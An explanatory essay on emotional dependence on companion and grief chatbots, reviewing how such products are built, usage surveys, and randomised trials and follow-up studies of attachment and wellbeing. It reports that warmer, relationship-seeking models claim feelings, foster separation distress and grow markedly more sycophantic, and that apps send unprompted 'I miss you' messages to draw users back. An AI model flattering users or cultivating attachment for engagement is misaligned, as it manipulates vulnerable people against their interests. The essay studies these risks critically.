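# Emotional dependence on companion and grief chatbots: the evidence, the commercial incentives, and whether regulation can manage the risk

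## What companion and grief chatbots are, and what counts as dependence

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some are apps sold for this purpose, such as Replika. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people have come to treat as confidants. A grief chatbot imitates a particular person who has died, using that person's messages or recordings, or other people's descriptions of them. It is also called a griefbot, deathbot or deadbot. In *Communing with the dead online*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler prefer "chatbots of the dead" because "deathbots" sounds to them like killing machines.

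The worry about both products is that some users will come to need them, and will lose sleep, neglect work or withdraw from other people as a result. Lawmakers have to decide whether this worry is justified and what to do about it. Addictive medicines are a partial precedent, since they also help many of the people who take them and harm some.

### A common origin

Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, grew out of a grief chatbot. Roman Mazurenko died in November 2015 after a car hit him. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a conversational-software start-up called Luka, recalls in Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend* that she had little left of him except their text messages. She used them to make a program that answered as he might have. According to Krueger and Osler, a neural network learned general Russian from more than 30 million lines of text and was also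 trained on thousands of Telegram messages between the two friends. Other people who had known Mazurenko wrote to the bot too. His mother said that reading its answers taught her things about her son, and that it "gives the illusion that he's here now", in an extract from Casey Newton's feature for The Verge in Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016).

Accounts differ slightly on how the memorial bot led to Replika. WNYC's *Talking to Myself* (2017) reports that other bereaved people asked Kuyda for bots of their own dead. Kuyda emphasizes that strangers confided in the bot, even though it imitated a man they had never met. She took this as a sign that many people wanted someone to listen. Replika came out in November 2017, and at first it still resembled the memorial bot. WNYC described an app that learned its user's phrases, emojis and jokes until it could write like that user.

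### How the products are made

A present-day companion runs on a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) stresses that little of the relationship is contained in the model, and explains that the model keeps nothing between one message and the next. Each time the user writes, the surrounding software sends the model the conversation again, and the model processes it from the beginning.

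Two further parts make this feel like one continuing character. The first is a persona, a written description of the character's name, temperament and history that the software supplies along with the conversation. Users can often write some of it. In some apps they type in a backstory that serves as the companion's "memories", and some ready-made companions come with a family or an anxiety disorder, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Basic customisation is typically free, while fuller control over looks, traits and voice tends to cost $10 to $20 a month in apps that charge for it.

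The other part is memory. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) lists the usual components: stored conversations, summaries of them, a profile of the user, and a retrieval system that adds relevant passages to the model's input. Kuyda explains why memory is harder for a companion than for an assistant. An assistant can search using the user's question, but a companion is supposed to bring up your daughter unasked and not mention the headache you had six months ago. Companions therefore need a second process that keeps checking which stored fact the user would welcome at that moment.

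Messages that the companion appears to send on its own are also triggered from outside the model. At a set time or after some event, a scheduler instructs the model to write a good-morning greeting or a check-in. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* describes the user as setting this schedule, but users cannot be the only ones who do. The law researcher Claire Boine told Scientific American that she received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after downloading Replika. Someone at the company had presumably chosen that default and could change it without changing the language model.

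A grief chatbot has the same parts, except that the dead person's data replaces the invented persona. Software Engineering Daily's *Bot Memorial with Eugenia Kuyda* describes the basic method as passing the person's messages through a machine-learning model until it reproduces their way of writing. A developer can do this by training a model further on the messages, or by giving an ordinary model samples to imitate. The data can also be recorded deliberately. James Vlahos, for example, made his "DadBot" from interviews he recorded with his father after the father's cancer diagnosis. Krueger and Osler mention a patent that Microsoft obtained in December 2020 for chatbots modelled on a specific person, with examples that include relatives, friends, celebrities and fictional characters. The same technique works whether the subject is dead, living or fictional. The difference is that a grief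 chatbot's user is already attached to the person it imitates, whereas a companion chatbot's user starts with no history with the persona.

### How many people use them

Download counts are the largest figures but the least informative, because many people who download an app open it only once or twice. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites 220 million downloads of companion apps from the Apple and Google stores by July 2025, including 60 million in the first half of that year, up 88% from a year earlier. Scientific American, which includes products such as China's Xiaoice, gives a total of more than half a billion, with tens of millions of people active each month, according to the companies. Replika alone reports over 30 million sign-ups.

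Surveys come closer to measuring actual use, and they show that most of it happens on products not sold as companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,026 British adults, a sample matched to the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. (The 68% must be a share of those who used AI for these purposes, since they made up only 33% of the sample.) A law that covered only dedicated companion apps would miss most of the behaviour it was meant to regulate.

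Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for emotional or social purposes vary a good deal. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of adults used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice (20% of those under 30), and 4% used them for company. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts significant emotional or social use at 27% of adults who go online. The gap is probably due more to differences in the questions than to differences in the people surveyed. Admitting to using a chatbot for "company" is different from admitting to "support" or "social use", and a question that counts anyone who tried it once in twelve months will produce a higher figure than one about habits.

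The broadest evidence on young people is a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). In the study, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so young people in general do not have chatbots in place of friends. In most countries, users most commonly gave the AI companionship a middling rating, though nearly half of Australian users called theirs high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else accounts for both.

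How intensively people use the dedicated apps is less clear. Kuyda says that Replika's users usually talk to it a couple of times a day, with one long session before sleep. But in an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users, reported by Scientific American, only 15% logged on daily, 42% did so a few times a week, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. Neither source gives much detail about the heaviest users, the group in which one would look for dependence.

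### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues do not treat this bond as healthy or unhealthy in itself, which seems right, since people are attached to many things that do them good. People can also become attached without believing the chatbot is a person. When the app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communications researcher Jaime Banks interviewed users in deep grief who knew their companions were software.

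Emotional dependence is a stronger condition, in which a person relies on the chatbot for emotional needs so heavily that they become distressed without it or lose other sources of support. Addiction, which is narrower still, is compulsive use that the person continues despite harm and cannot readily stop.

The medical terms tolerance and withdrawal often come up alongside these. Tolerance is needing more of something to get the same effect, and withdrawal is the set of symptoms that follow when a person stops or cuts down. With opioids both are physical, and a patient who takes them exactly as prescribed for months may develop both without being addicted. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, tolerance and withdrawal therefore do not count towards an opioid use disorder in patients who take opioids only under proper medical supervision.

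Tolerance and withdrawal are analogies when applied to chatbots. Tolerance might mean that an hour of conversation comforts a user less than twenty minutes once did, but one would also expect longer conversations in any growing friendship. Withdrawal might mean restlessness and low mood during an outage, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary sadness at losing something one values.

The distinction between liking and wanting is more useful here. Liking is the pleasure a thing gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. Kirk and colleagues explain that the two normally move together, because people pursue what they enjoy, but a person can also keep wanting something while enjoying it less and less. This pattern is severe but rare in drug and gambling addiction, and mild and common in people who spend an evening on their phones long after losing interest. Hours of use alone would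 not reveal the pattern, but researchers can look for it, and Kirk and colleagues report early signs of it in their trials.

Two invented users illustrate the differences between attachment, dependence and addiction. Ruth talks to her companion chatbot for half an hour most evenings. She has given it a name, tells it about her day, and would be sorry to lose it. When the service fails for a weekend, she is annoyed and rings her sister. She is attached to the chatbot but not dependent on it. Owen began in the same way, but he now talks to his until two in the morning and has stopped answering his friends, whom he finds harder work. During the same outage, he can't sleep and misses a day's work. He has become dependent as well as attached. Whether he is also addicted depends on whether he has tried and failed to cut down, and whether he carries on despite seeing the harm it does him.

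Hours of use alone would not have distinguished Owen from Ruth. A housebound woman might talk to a chatbot for as long as Owen does without having given up any relationships. Reactions also range from Ruth's being sorry to Owen's sleepless weekend with no obvious dividing line, so anyone counting dependent users has to choose a cut-off.

### What the questionnaires ask, and the missing diagnosis

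Researchers have written several questionnaires for this purpose, and they measure different things. Chen and colleagues began by interviewing 52 Chinese users who already had emotional ties to an AI, 35 of whom called the relationship romantic. They asked, among other things, how the users would feel if their whole chat history vanished and the AI no longer knew them. They used the answers to draw up an inventory, tested it on 673 users and cut it to 20 items under four headings: emotional realism (the bond feels genuine, whatever the user knows about the software), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Separation anxiety bears most directly on dependence, since someone in Ruth's position could score high on the other three.

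Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended, and whether they had wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions or had acted on its advice. Some other instruments adapt the criteria for substance addiction. Others, such as the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, measure absorption and problematic engagement with one product.

It is doubtful how well such scales match experience. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but existing measures did not classify this group as dependent. The scales may be missing something, but participants also used the word differently, to describe constant use, saving effort, and handing over tasks they could once do themselves. When asked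 whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, the 74 gave a median answer of 2 on a five-point scale. A headline figure for young people "dependent on AI" may therefore be very weak evidence of emotional dependence.

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals includes chatbot addiction. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, includes only one addiction that doesn't involve a substance, gambling disorder, and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Milton and colleagues note that applying ideas from substance addiction risks treating ordinary heavy use as an illness. The products could still be harmful, since people had played video games for decades before gaming disorder entered the ICD. Without a diagnosis, clinicians have no agreed threshold and health services have no case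 counts, so a regulator who waits for either may wait a long time.

### What a regulator has to find out

A regulator has to answer three separate questions about these products. The first is whether the product causes the harm. Lonely people may be the ones who seek it out, and Gallup's survey could not exclude that possibility. The second is why the product is built as it is. The persona, the memory and the unprompted "I miss you" are design choices, and if they make money, a company will have reason to keep them even after it learns that they hurt some users. The third is which control reduces the harm enough to justify its drawbacks. People like Ruth would lose something they enjoy, and people like Owen may be harmed by suddenly losing the chatbot.

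## Testing by experiment whether a chatbot causes dependence

Like Gallup's survey, Owen's case doesn't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot came first. His chatbot may have drawn him away from his friends, or he may already have been drifting away from them.

Random assignment removes this doubt. If researchers randomly decide who gets which chatbot, loneliness, age, shyness and recent divorces will be spread about equally across the groups, as will traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the chatbot. Statistically adjusting survey results is weaker because it can only account for traits the survey measured.

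But a trial shows only the effect of whatever differed between its groups. In the two main trials of dependence, each lasting about a month, everyone talked to a chatbot. The trials could therefore show whether one group became more dependent than another, but not whether talking to a chatbot causes more dependence than not talking to one.

### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues ran the larger trial with 2,028 UK adults between April and June 2025. Participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, a model with public weights, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was, meaning how far it invited a personal bond by claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself and expressing personal investment in the user.

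The obvious way to do this is to give the model written instructions, but users can talk a model out of those. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through ("act more like a tool"), models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth. The researchers therefore intervened inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained one further list of numbers, a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of warm and reserved replies. When they added the vector to the activations at one middle layer, warm replies became more likely, and when they subtracted it, reserved replies did. If h is the activations and v the vector, the altered model works with

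h + λv

where λ (lambda) sets the dose. The trial used five values: −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), 0.5 and 1 (the warmest). Requests for a different manner barely moved a model steered in this way. In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, also rose with λ. On a standard test it went from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Warmer models were therefore also more sycophantic, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

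The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants talked about their emotional wellbeing or about UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

### Falling appeal and rising attachment

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking models (λ above zero) scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, a fall of 62% before rounding. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about three points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19 points a session. A little over half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to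 the relationship-avoiding models.

Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the conversations had ended, which the researchers called separation distress. It was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking models and grew faster with them. At the end, people who had used those models also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.83 points higher, after adjustment for their initial ratings. Among people who had only one session, the model's warmth made no detectable difference to that likelihood a month later, so repeated use seems to matter.

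This is a mild form of wanting without liking. The same could be said of a good marriage, in which excitement fades and the thought of separation becomes worse. Kirk and colleagues address this objection by arguing that people in a healthy relationship come to feel better understood as the novelty wears off, whereas their participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with the warmer models. That is a fair answer, though a month is a short time to judge how a relationship matures.

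The researchers also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. After a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with about 28% after a single session, a figure implied by the reported odds ratio of 2.02. People may be politer to something they have talked to twenty times. The researchers also did not randomly assign participants to the two studies, so the gap might reflect who joined which. Within the month-long trial, goodbyes were common even with the coldest model, and warm and cold models did not differ significantly overall.

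### The effects of dose, topic and memory

The effects peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, whereas with most drugs of abuse a larger dose brings a greater risk of dependence. At this setting, people found the model most engaging, felt most attached to it and most wanted AI company in future. At λ = 1 they liked it less and were less attached. Kirk and colleagues suggest an "uncanny valley" effect, in which a model's claims of lived experience may put users off in the same way that robots that look almost human make people uncomfortable.

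Ordinary products are already close to the level of relationship-seeking at which attachment peaks. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that the average rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28. Making an assistant somewhat friendlier would therefore move it towards the point of greatest attachment, possibly without any user finding it extreme.

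On some measures, the topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the model's warmth. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on the questions about relying on the AI for help and advice, while warmth added 2.71 points. The gap in reliance between people who discussed emotional topics and those who discussed politics grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

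Memory made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising given how much companion companies invest in it. Participants did notice it. When asked whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, those with the memory version gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the rest. But participants also thought warm models remembered more, even when those models had no memory. The memory consisted of summaries from a single month, so the result may not hold for an app someone has used for three years.

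### No benefit to health, and no clear harm

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking behaviour changed neither score. Its estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, which excludes all but a very small average effect. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month.

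Those who discussed their emotions ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, however, the emotional talkers were no worse off, while the political talkers were slightly better. Kirk and colleagues read this as an opportunity cost. People lost nothing by talking about their feelings to a chatbot, except that they might have spent the time on something better. (This comparison, too, was between groups that nobody had randomised.)

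Participants became attached to the chatbot during the month, but the researchers found no average harm to health from its warmth. This is a good argument that the alarm is overdone. However, an average can hide serious harm to a few people, because one participant in fifty could become much worse without changing it detectably. The researchers had to examine individuals to look for such people.

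### The number needed to harm

The researchers fitted two straight lines for each participant, one to the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and one to the four weekly ratings of separation distress. If the first line sloped down and the second sloped up, they put the person in a group they call decoupled dependency, which contained 23.0% of participants.

They then compared two groups of about 400 people. One group had talked about emotions with relationship-seeking models, roughly as companion users do, and the other had talked about politics with relationship-avoiding models. The odds ratio for the dependency profile was 1.70. The number needed to harm was 11, meaning that for every 11 people in the first group, one more would show the profile than if all 11 had been in the second.

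An odds ratio gives a number needed to harm only when combined with a base rate, the share of people who would show the profile anyway. These two figures, with 23.0% of the whole sample in the profile, imply a base rate of about 18%. The arithmetic runs as follows:

- Odds in the comparison group: 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.220
- Odds in the companion-like group: 0.220 × 1.70 = 0.373
- Risk in the companion-like group: 0.373 ÷ 1.373 = 0.272, or about 27%
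- Extra risk: 0.272 − 0.18 = 0.092
- Number needed to harm: 1 ÷ 0.092 = 10.9, or 11

(The first version of the paper gave an odds ratio of 1.63, and with the same base rate that works out at 12.)

Among a million users, the extra risk means about 90,000 more people with the profile, on top of the roughly 180,000 who would have shown it with the cold political chatbot. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error is wide, and the extra risk could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 percentage points, or 30,000 to 150,000 people in a million.

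Kirk and colleagues' figure does not apply to more serious conditions. If only 2% of users would otherwise develop a dependence bad enough to need help, and the same odds ratio applied, the risk would rise to about 3.4%. The number needed to harm would be 74, or about 13,500 extra cases per million users. That might still justify action, but nobody has measured either the baseline risk or the odds ratio for dependence this severe.

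### How many people would fit the profile by chance

The dependency profile is a pattern of falling "liking" ratings and rising "wanting" ratings. It is not a diagnosis, and nobody has shown that people who fit it lose sleep or friends. It also has no category for people whose feelings stayed the same. Even if nobody's feelings changed all month, their ratings would still vary from day to day, and almost every fitted line would slope slightly up or down. About half of the liking lines would slope down and about half of the wanting lines would slope up, so about a quarter of participants would show "dependency" by chance.

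Sadness rose on average, so wanting rose in more participants than it fell in. Adding up the published shares for the four groups, wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, 28.0% of participants would have shown both.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Observed | Expected if liking and wanting were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | rises | rises | 45.2% | 40.2% |
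| Aligned disengagement | falls | falls | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| Satiation | rises | falls | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Dependency | falls | rises | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The dependency profile was therefore less common than it would have been if liking and wanting had varied independently. For most participants, the two rose or fell together, as they normally do. The 23% is not a reliable estimate of the share of users who become dependent on a chatbot.

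The difference between the groups is better evidence, because noise should affect randomised groups equally and cannot easily explain 27% against 18%. Part of the difference may still come from how the profile is defined. Half of the definition is falling liking, and the warm models began with high ratings that had further to fall, while ratings of the cold models began low and rose. More of the warm group would then fit that half, even though they still found their model more engaging on the last day than the others found theirs. The other half, rising separation distress, has a similar weakness, because the rise came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good and someone like Ruth would be expected to feel some sadness.

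The trial also could not have detected compulsive use, because the researchers paid people £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, to talk for ten minutes at a time on a fixed timetable. Participants had no opportunity to keep talking late into the night. The trial does provide good evidence that a warmer manner makes people somewhat more attached and more inclined to seek such company again, but it is still unclear whether it makes anyone dependent.

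### What changed between two versions of the ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a commercial chatbot by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. They defined emotional dependence as distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

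The March 2025 abstract said that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. It also said that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of any assigned condition, and instead emphasizes that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. News stories and papers that cite this trial for the benefits of voice rely on results that the researchers no longer put forward.

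A flaw in the first analysis could have produced such results. It compared people who had used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, but the assigned condition itself affected that time. Adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can reintroduce the bias that random assignment removes. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and expressive-voice users 6.16, so a text user who spent six minutes was likely to be keener than a voice user who spent the same time. If keen users tend to be more dependent, voice will appear to reduce dependence among people with equal use, even if it has no effect.

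Finding no significant effect does not prove that voice and topic are harmless, because the participants had little dependence for a chatbot's design to increase or reduce. After the first week, they averaged 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, and they used the chatbot for only a little over five minutes a day.

People most often cite the finding on heavy use as evidence of harm. Average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28, and participants who spent longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. But participants chose how long they used the chatbot. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for longer and also become lonelier, and adjusting for his initial scores would not account for the breakup. Dependence could also lead people to use the chatbot more. These explanations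 fit the finding as well as the view that heavy use does harm.

### Whom people would rather talk to

A later analysis of the same trial did find an effect of assigned topic, but on a different outcome. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to a question about whom participants would want to talk to about personal issues, where they could tick the chatbot, a human, or both. Among those assigned personal conversations, the share ticking the chatbot rose from 31.6% to 43.2% over the month, and the share ticking a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those who could talk about anything, the chatbot share rose by 9.5 percentage points and the human share fell by 5.4. Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither share moved by more than 1.5 points. After adjustment for participants' initial answers, the odds of choosing the chatbot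 were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal group.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper accompanying the trial, concludes that ordinary use of a general assistant redirects people away from human connection, and that laws aimed at companion apps are therefore too narrow. A broader scope would fit the survey figures on where people seek company from AI. But the paper's title claims more than the trial showed. Participants who ticked the box for the chatbot were only stating a preference, and almost three-quarters of the personal group still ticked a human. In the same trial, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of topic on emotional dependence or on how much people socialised. A month of practice may have taught participants only that a chatbot is tolerable to confide in.

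The groups were also uneven at the outset, when 31.6% of the personal group but only 20.2% of the impersonal group chose the chatbot. With roughly 330 people in each group, random assignment would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred trials. The exclusions may be the cause. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 entered the analysis, mainly because the others had missed surveys or daily tasks or had hardly used the chatbot. If different topics drove away different kinds of people, random assignment no longer guaranteed comparable groups. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who began, with no difference in retention between conditions, so their results deserve more trust.

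Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments, one in autumn 2025 with GPT-4o and one in spring 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. A lottery then assigned them to talk to one of the two for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that a choice or experience makes similar ones more likely in future.

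The starting preferences suggest that most of the gap came from people who became more willing to choose a person after five minutes with a human stranger. Before the conversation, about 62% of this group had preferred an AI, and that share fell by almost 17 points. Among those who went on to talk to the AI, about 68% had already preferred one, and the share rose by only two or three points. These before-and-after figures are only a guide, because the question changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger". Talking to the AI did sway some people who had wanted a human, but the larger shift was towards human conversation, which is encouraging.

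A smaller trial with a better comparison most directly challenges the talk of addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a preregistered study that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a small group who became dependent. A habit is also different from emotional dependence, which can lead people to give up friends. Still, the result shows why a control activity matters, because researchers who followed only the companion users might have blamed the companion for a habit that almost any pleasant daily task could create.

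### What a better trial would need

A decisive trial would include a group with no companion chatbot, and preferably another given an equally pleasant activity. It would also have to last longer than a month, and six months would be a reasonable minimum. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, liking was still falling and separation distress still rising when measurement stopped, and nobody knows whether they would have levelled off by the third month or kept diverging.

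Participants would use a real product as often as they liked, since a fixed schedule would prevent overuse. The product would keep its persona, long memory and unprompted messages. The chatbots in both large trials lacked most of these features and ran on models that are old by the standards of late 2026. The company that runs an app is best placed to vary such features one at a time, for instance by switching off the "I miss you" messages for a random half of its users.

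Most of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion app, and Kirk and colleagues deliberately recruited a cross-section of the public, so neither study focused on the people most at risk. Including those people raises an ethical problem, because researchers could hardly give an isolated, depressed teenager a product they suspect of causing dependence. They could, however, recruit adults who already use such a product heavily and randomly assign half of them to a less insistent version. Nobody would face a new risk, and a regulator would learn whether changing the design helps.

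The trial should then pause some participants' access to the chatbot for a week or two, at a randomly chosen time, and compare them with participants who still have it. Kirk and colleagues did not follow people after the conversations ended to see how they coped. Researchers would record sleep, mood, missed work and contact with friends every day, and note who tried to get round the pause. It would also be useful to know if someone like Owen slept badly at first but recovered within three days. Drug researchers look for withdrawal in a similar way when they assess whether a new medicine could lead to addiction.

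Finally, the researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as dependence. Existing scales matched young adults' own accounts poorly in the survey by Milton and colleagues, but some of their items are useful, such as one about feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when unable to use a chatbot. A sensible definition might combine an answer of that kind with something observable, such as lost sleep during the pause or repeated failure to cut down. Few people would meet such a strict definition, so the trial would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3.4%, it would need about 2,200 people in each of two groups. That is more than twice as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited for their month-long trial, but a tiny share of any large app's users.

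## Judging harm and benefit among people who already use companions

Nobody has run a trial like that. Researchers have learned about long or heavy use from people who already had a companion, using their survey answers, saved chats and accounts of what the chatbot did for them. Unlike participants in the month-long trials, these people chose the product, used it as much as they liked and often kept it for more than a year. But they may also have differed from other people before they started using it.

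### Stated motives and saved chats

People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are a poor guide to what they do with it. A Stanford-led team surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters or make their own (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Asked for one main reason, 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Of the 237 who donated chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

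Part of this gap comes from differences in measurement. The first question allowed only one answer, while a single conversation was enough to count someone in the last figure, and donors gave about 20 sessions each. Donors also chose which chats to share. Some of the affection was play, since romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of sessions, and a user may treat a love story with an invented character much like a novel. One figure in the paper also looks wrong. The paper reports that only 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use had companionship conversations, which could fit the 92.9% only if most donors had named it.

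Among users who did not name companionship as their main use, 46.8% still described the chatbot in companionship terms. A survey question about main purpose alone will therefore miss most of the people who treat a chatbot as a friend. The chats also included subjects that people might not mention in a survey, such as suicidal thoughts, which were involved in 18.0% of the conversations where users disclosed the most about themselves.

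### Whether loneliness comes first

People who named companionship as their main use scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users, apparently in points on a seven-point scale. The other two measures of companionship showed smaller gaps in the same direction. But heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being. This may be partly because the scale for intensity of use included a question about whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbots, and cheerful people may be more likely to agree.

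The headline of *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, overstates these results. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not observe anyone getting worse. They also acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

This rival explanation could account for the whole gap. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 users are very lonely and have a well-being score of 3, that the other 800 have a score of 5, and that the chatbot affects nobody. Suppose also that 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others use it mainly for companionship:

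- Companionship users: 60 lonely people and 80 others, with an average score of 4.14
- Other users: 140 lonely people and 720 others, with an average score of 4.67

The difference is 0.53, slightly more than the real study found, although the chatbot has done no harm at all.

Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the number of close ties, the gap in well-being was 0.22 and only just statistically significant. That analysis left out intensity of use, so the fall from 0.48 is only a rough guide to the effect of adjusting for close ties. They found no sign that companionship made up for having few close ties, which counts against the idea that chatbots can stand in for missing friends.

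### One year later

A follow-up survey can show whether earlier use predicts later unhappiness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again an average of about 362 days later. Its initial sample closely resembles that of the earlier survey, and the recruitment dates overlap, so many of the same people probably took part in both. The 2026 study therefore doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

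The researchers measured how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship and how much they disclosed to it. None of these directly predicted well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for initial well-being and for use at the second survey. They did find a very weak indirect link. People who used the app more at the start tended to use it more a year later, and those who used it more at that point had lower well-being. Through this link, initial use that was one standard deviation more intensive predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower. An effect that small is also compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who found no average effect of a chatbot's warmth on emotional health.

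The proposed explanation is that chatbot use reduces the time people spend with others. Those who used the app more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the published figures do not support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being. For intensity of use, the path through in-person contact was −0.02, while −0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for that contact. In-person contact therefore explained only about a quarter of the link, although the remainder was not statistically significant.

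A more serious problem is that the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with later use and later well-being. A bout of depression in the tenth month could therefore explain all three. The researchers replaced later use with simulated values for use at some point between the surveys. The association with lower well-being persisted, but it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. Recent use may matter more, or low mood may be driving recent use.

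The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. To adjust for this, the researchers used a Heckman correction. They used the initial survey answers and the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific to estimate that person's chance of returning, then added a correction term based on this estimate to their models of well-being. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The number of completed tasks is a reasonable choice, although people who do a lot of paid survey work may be unusual in other ways.

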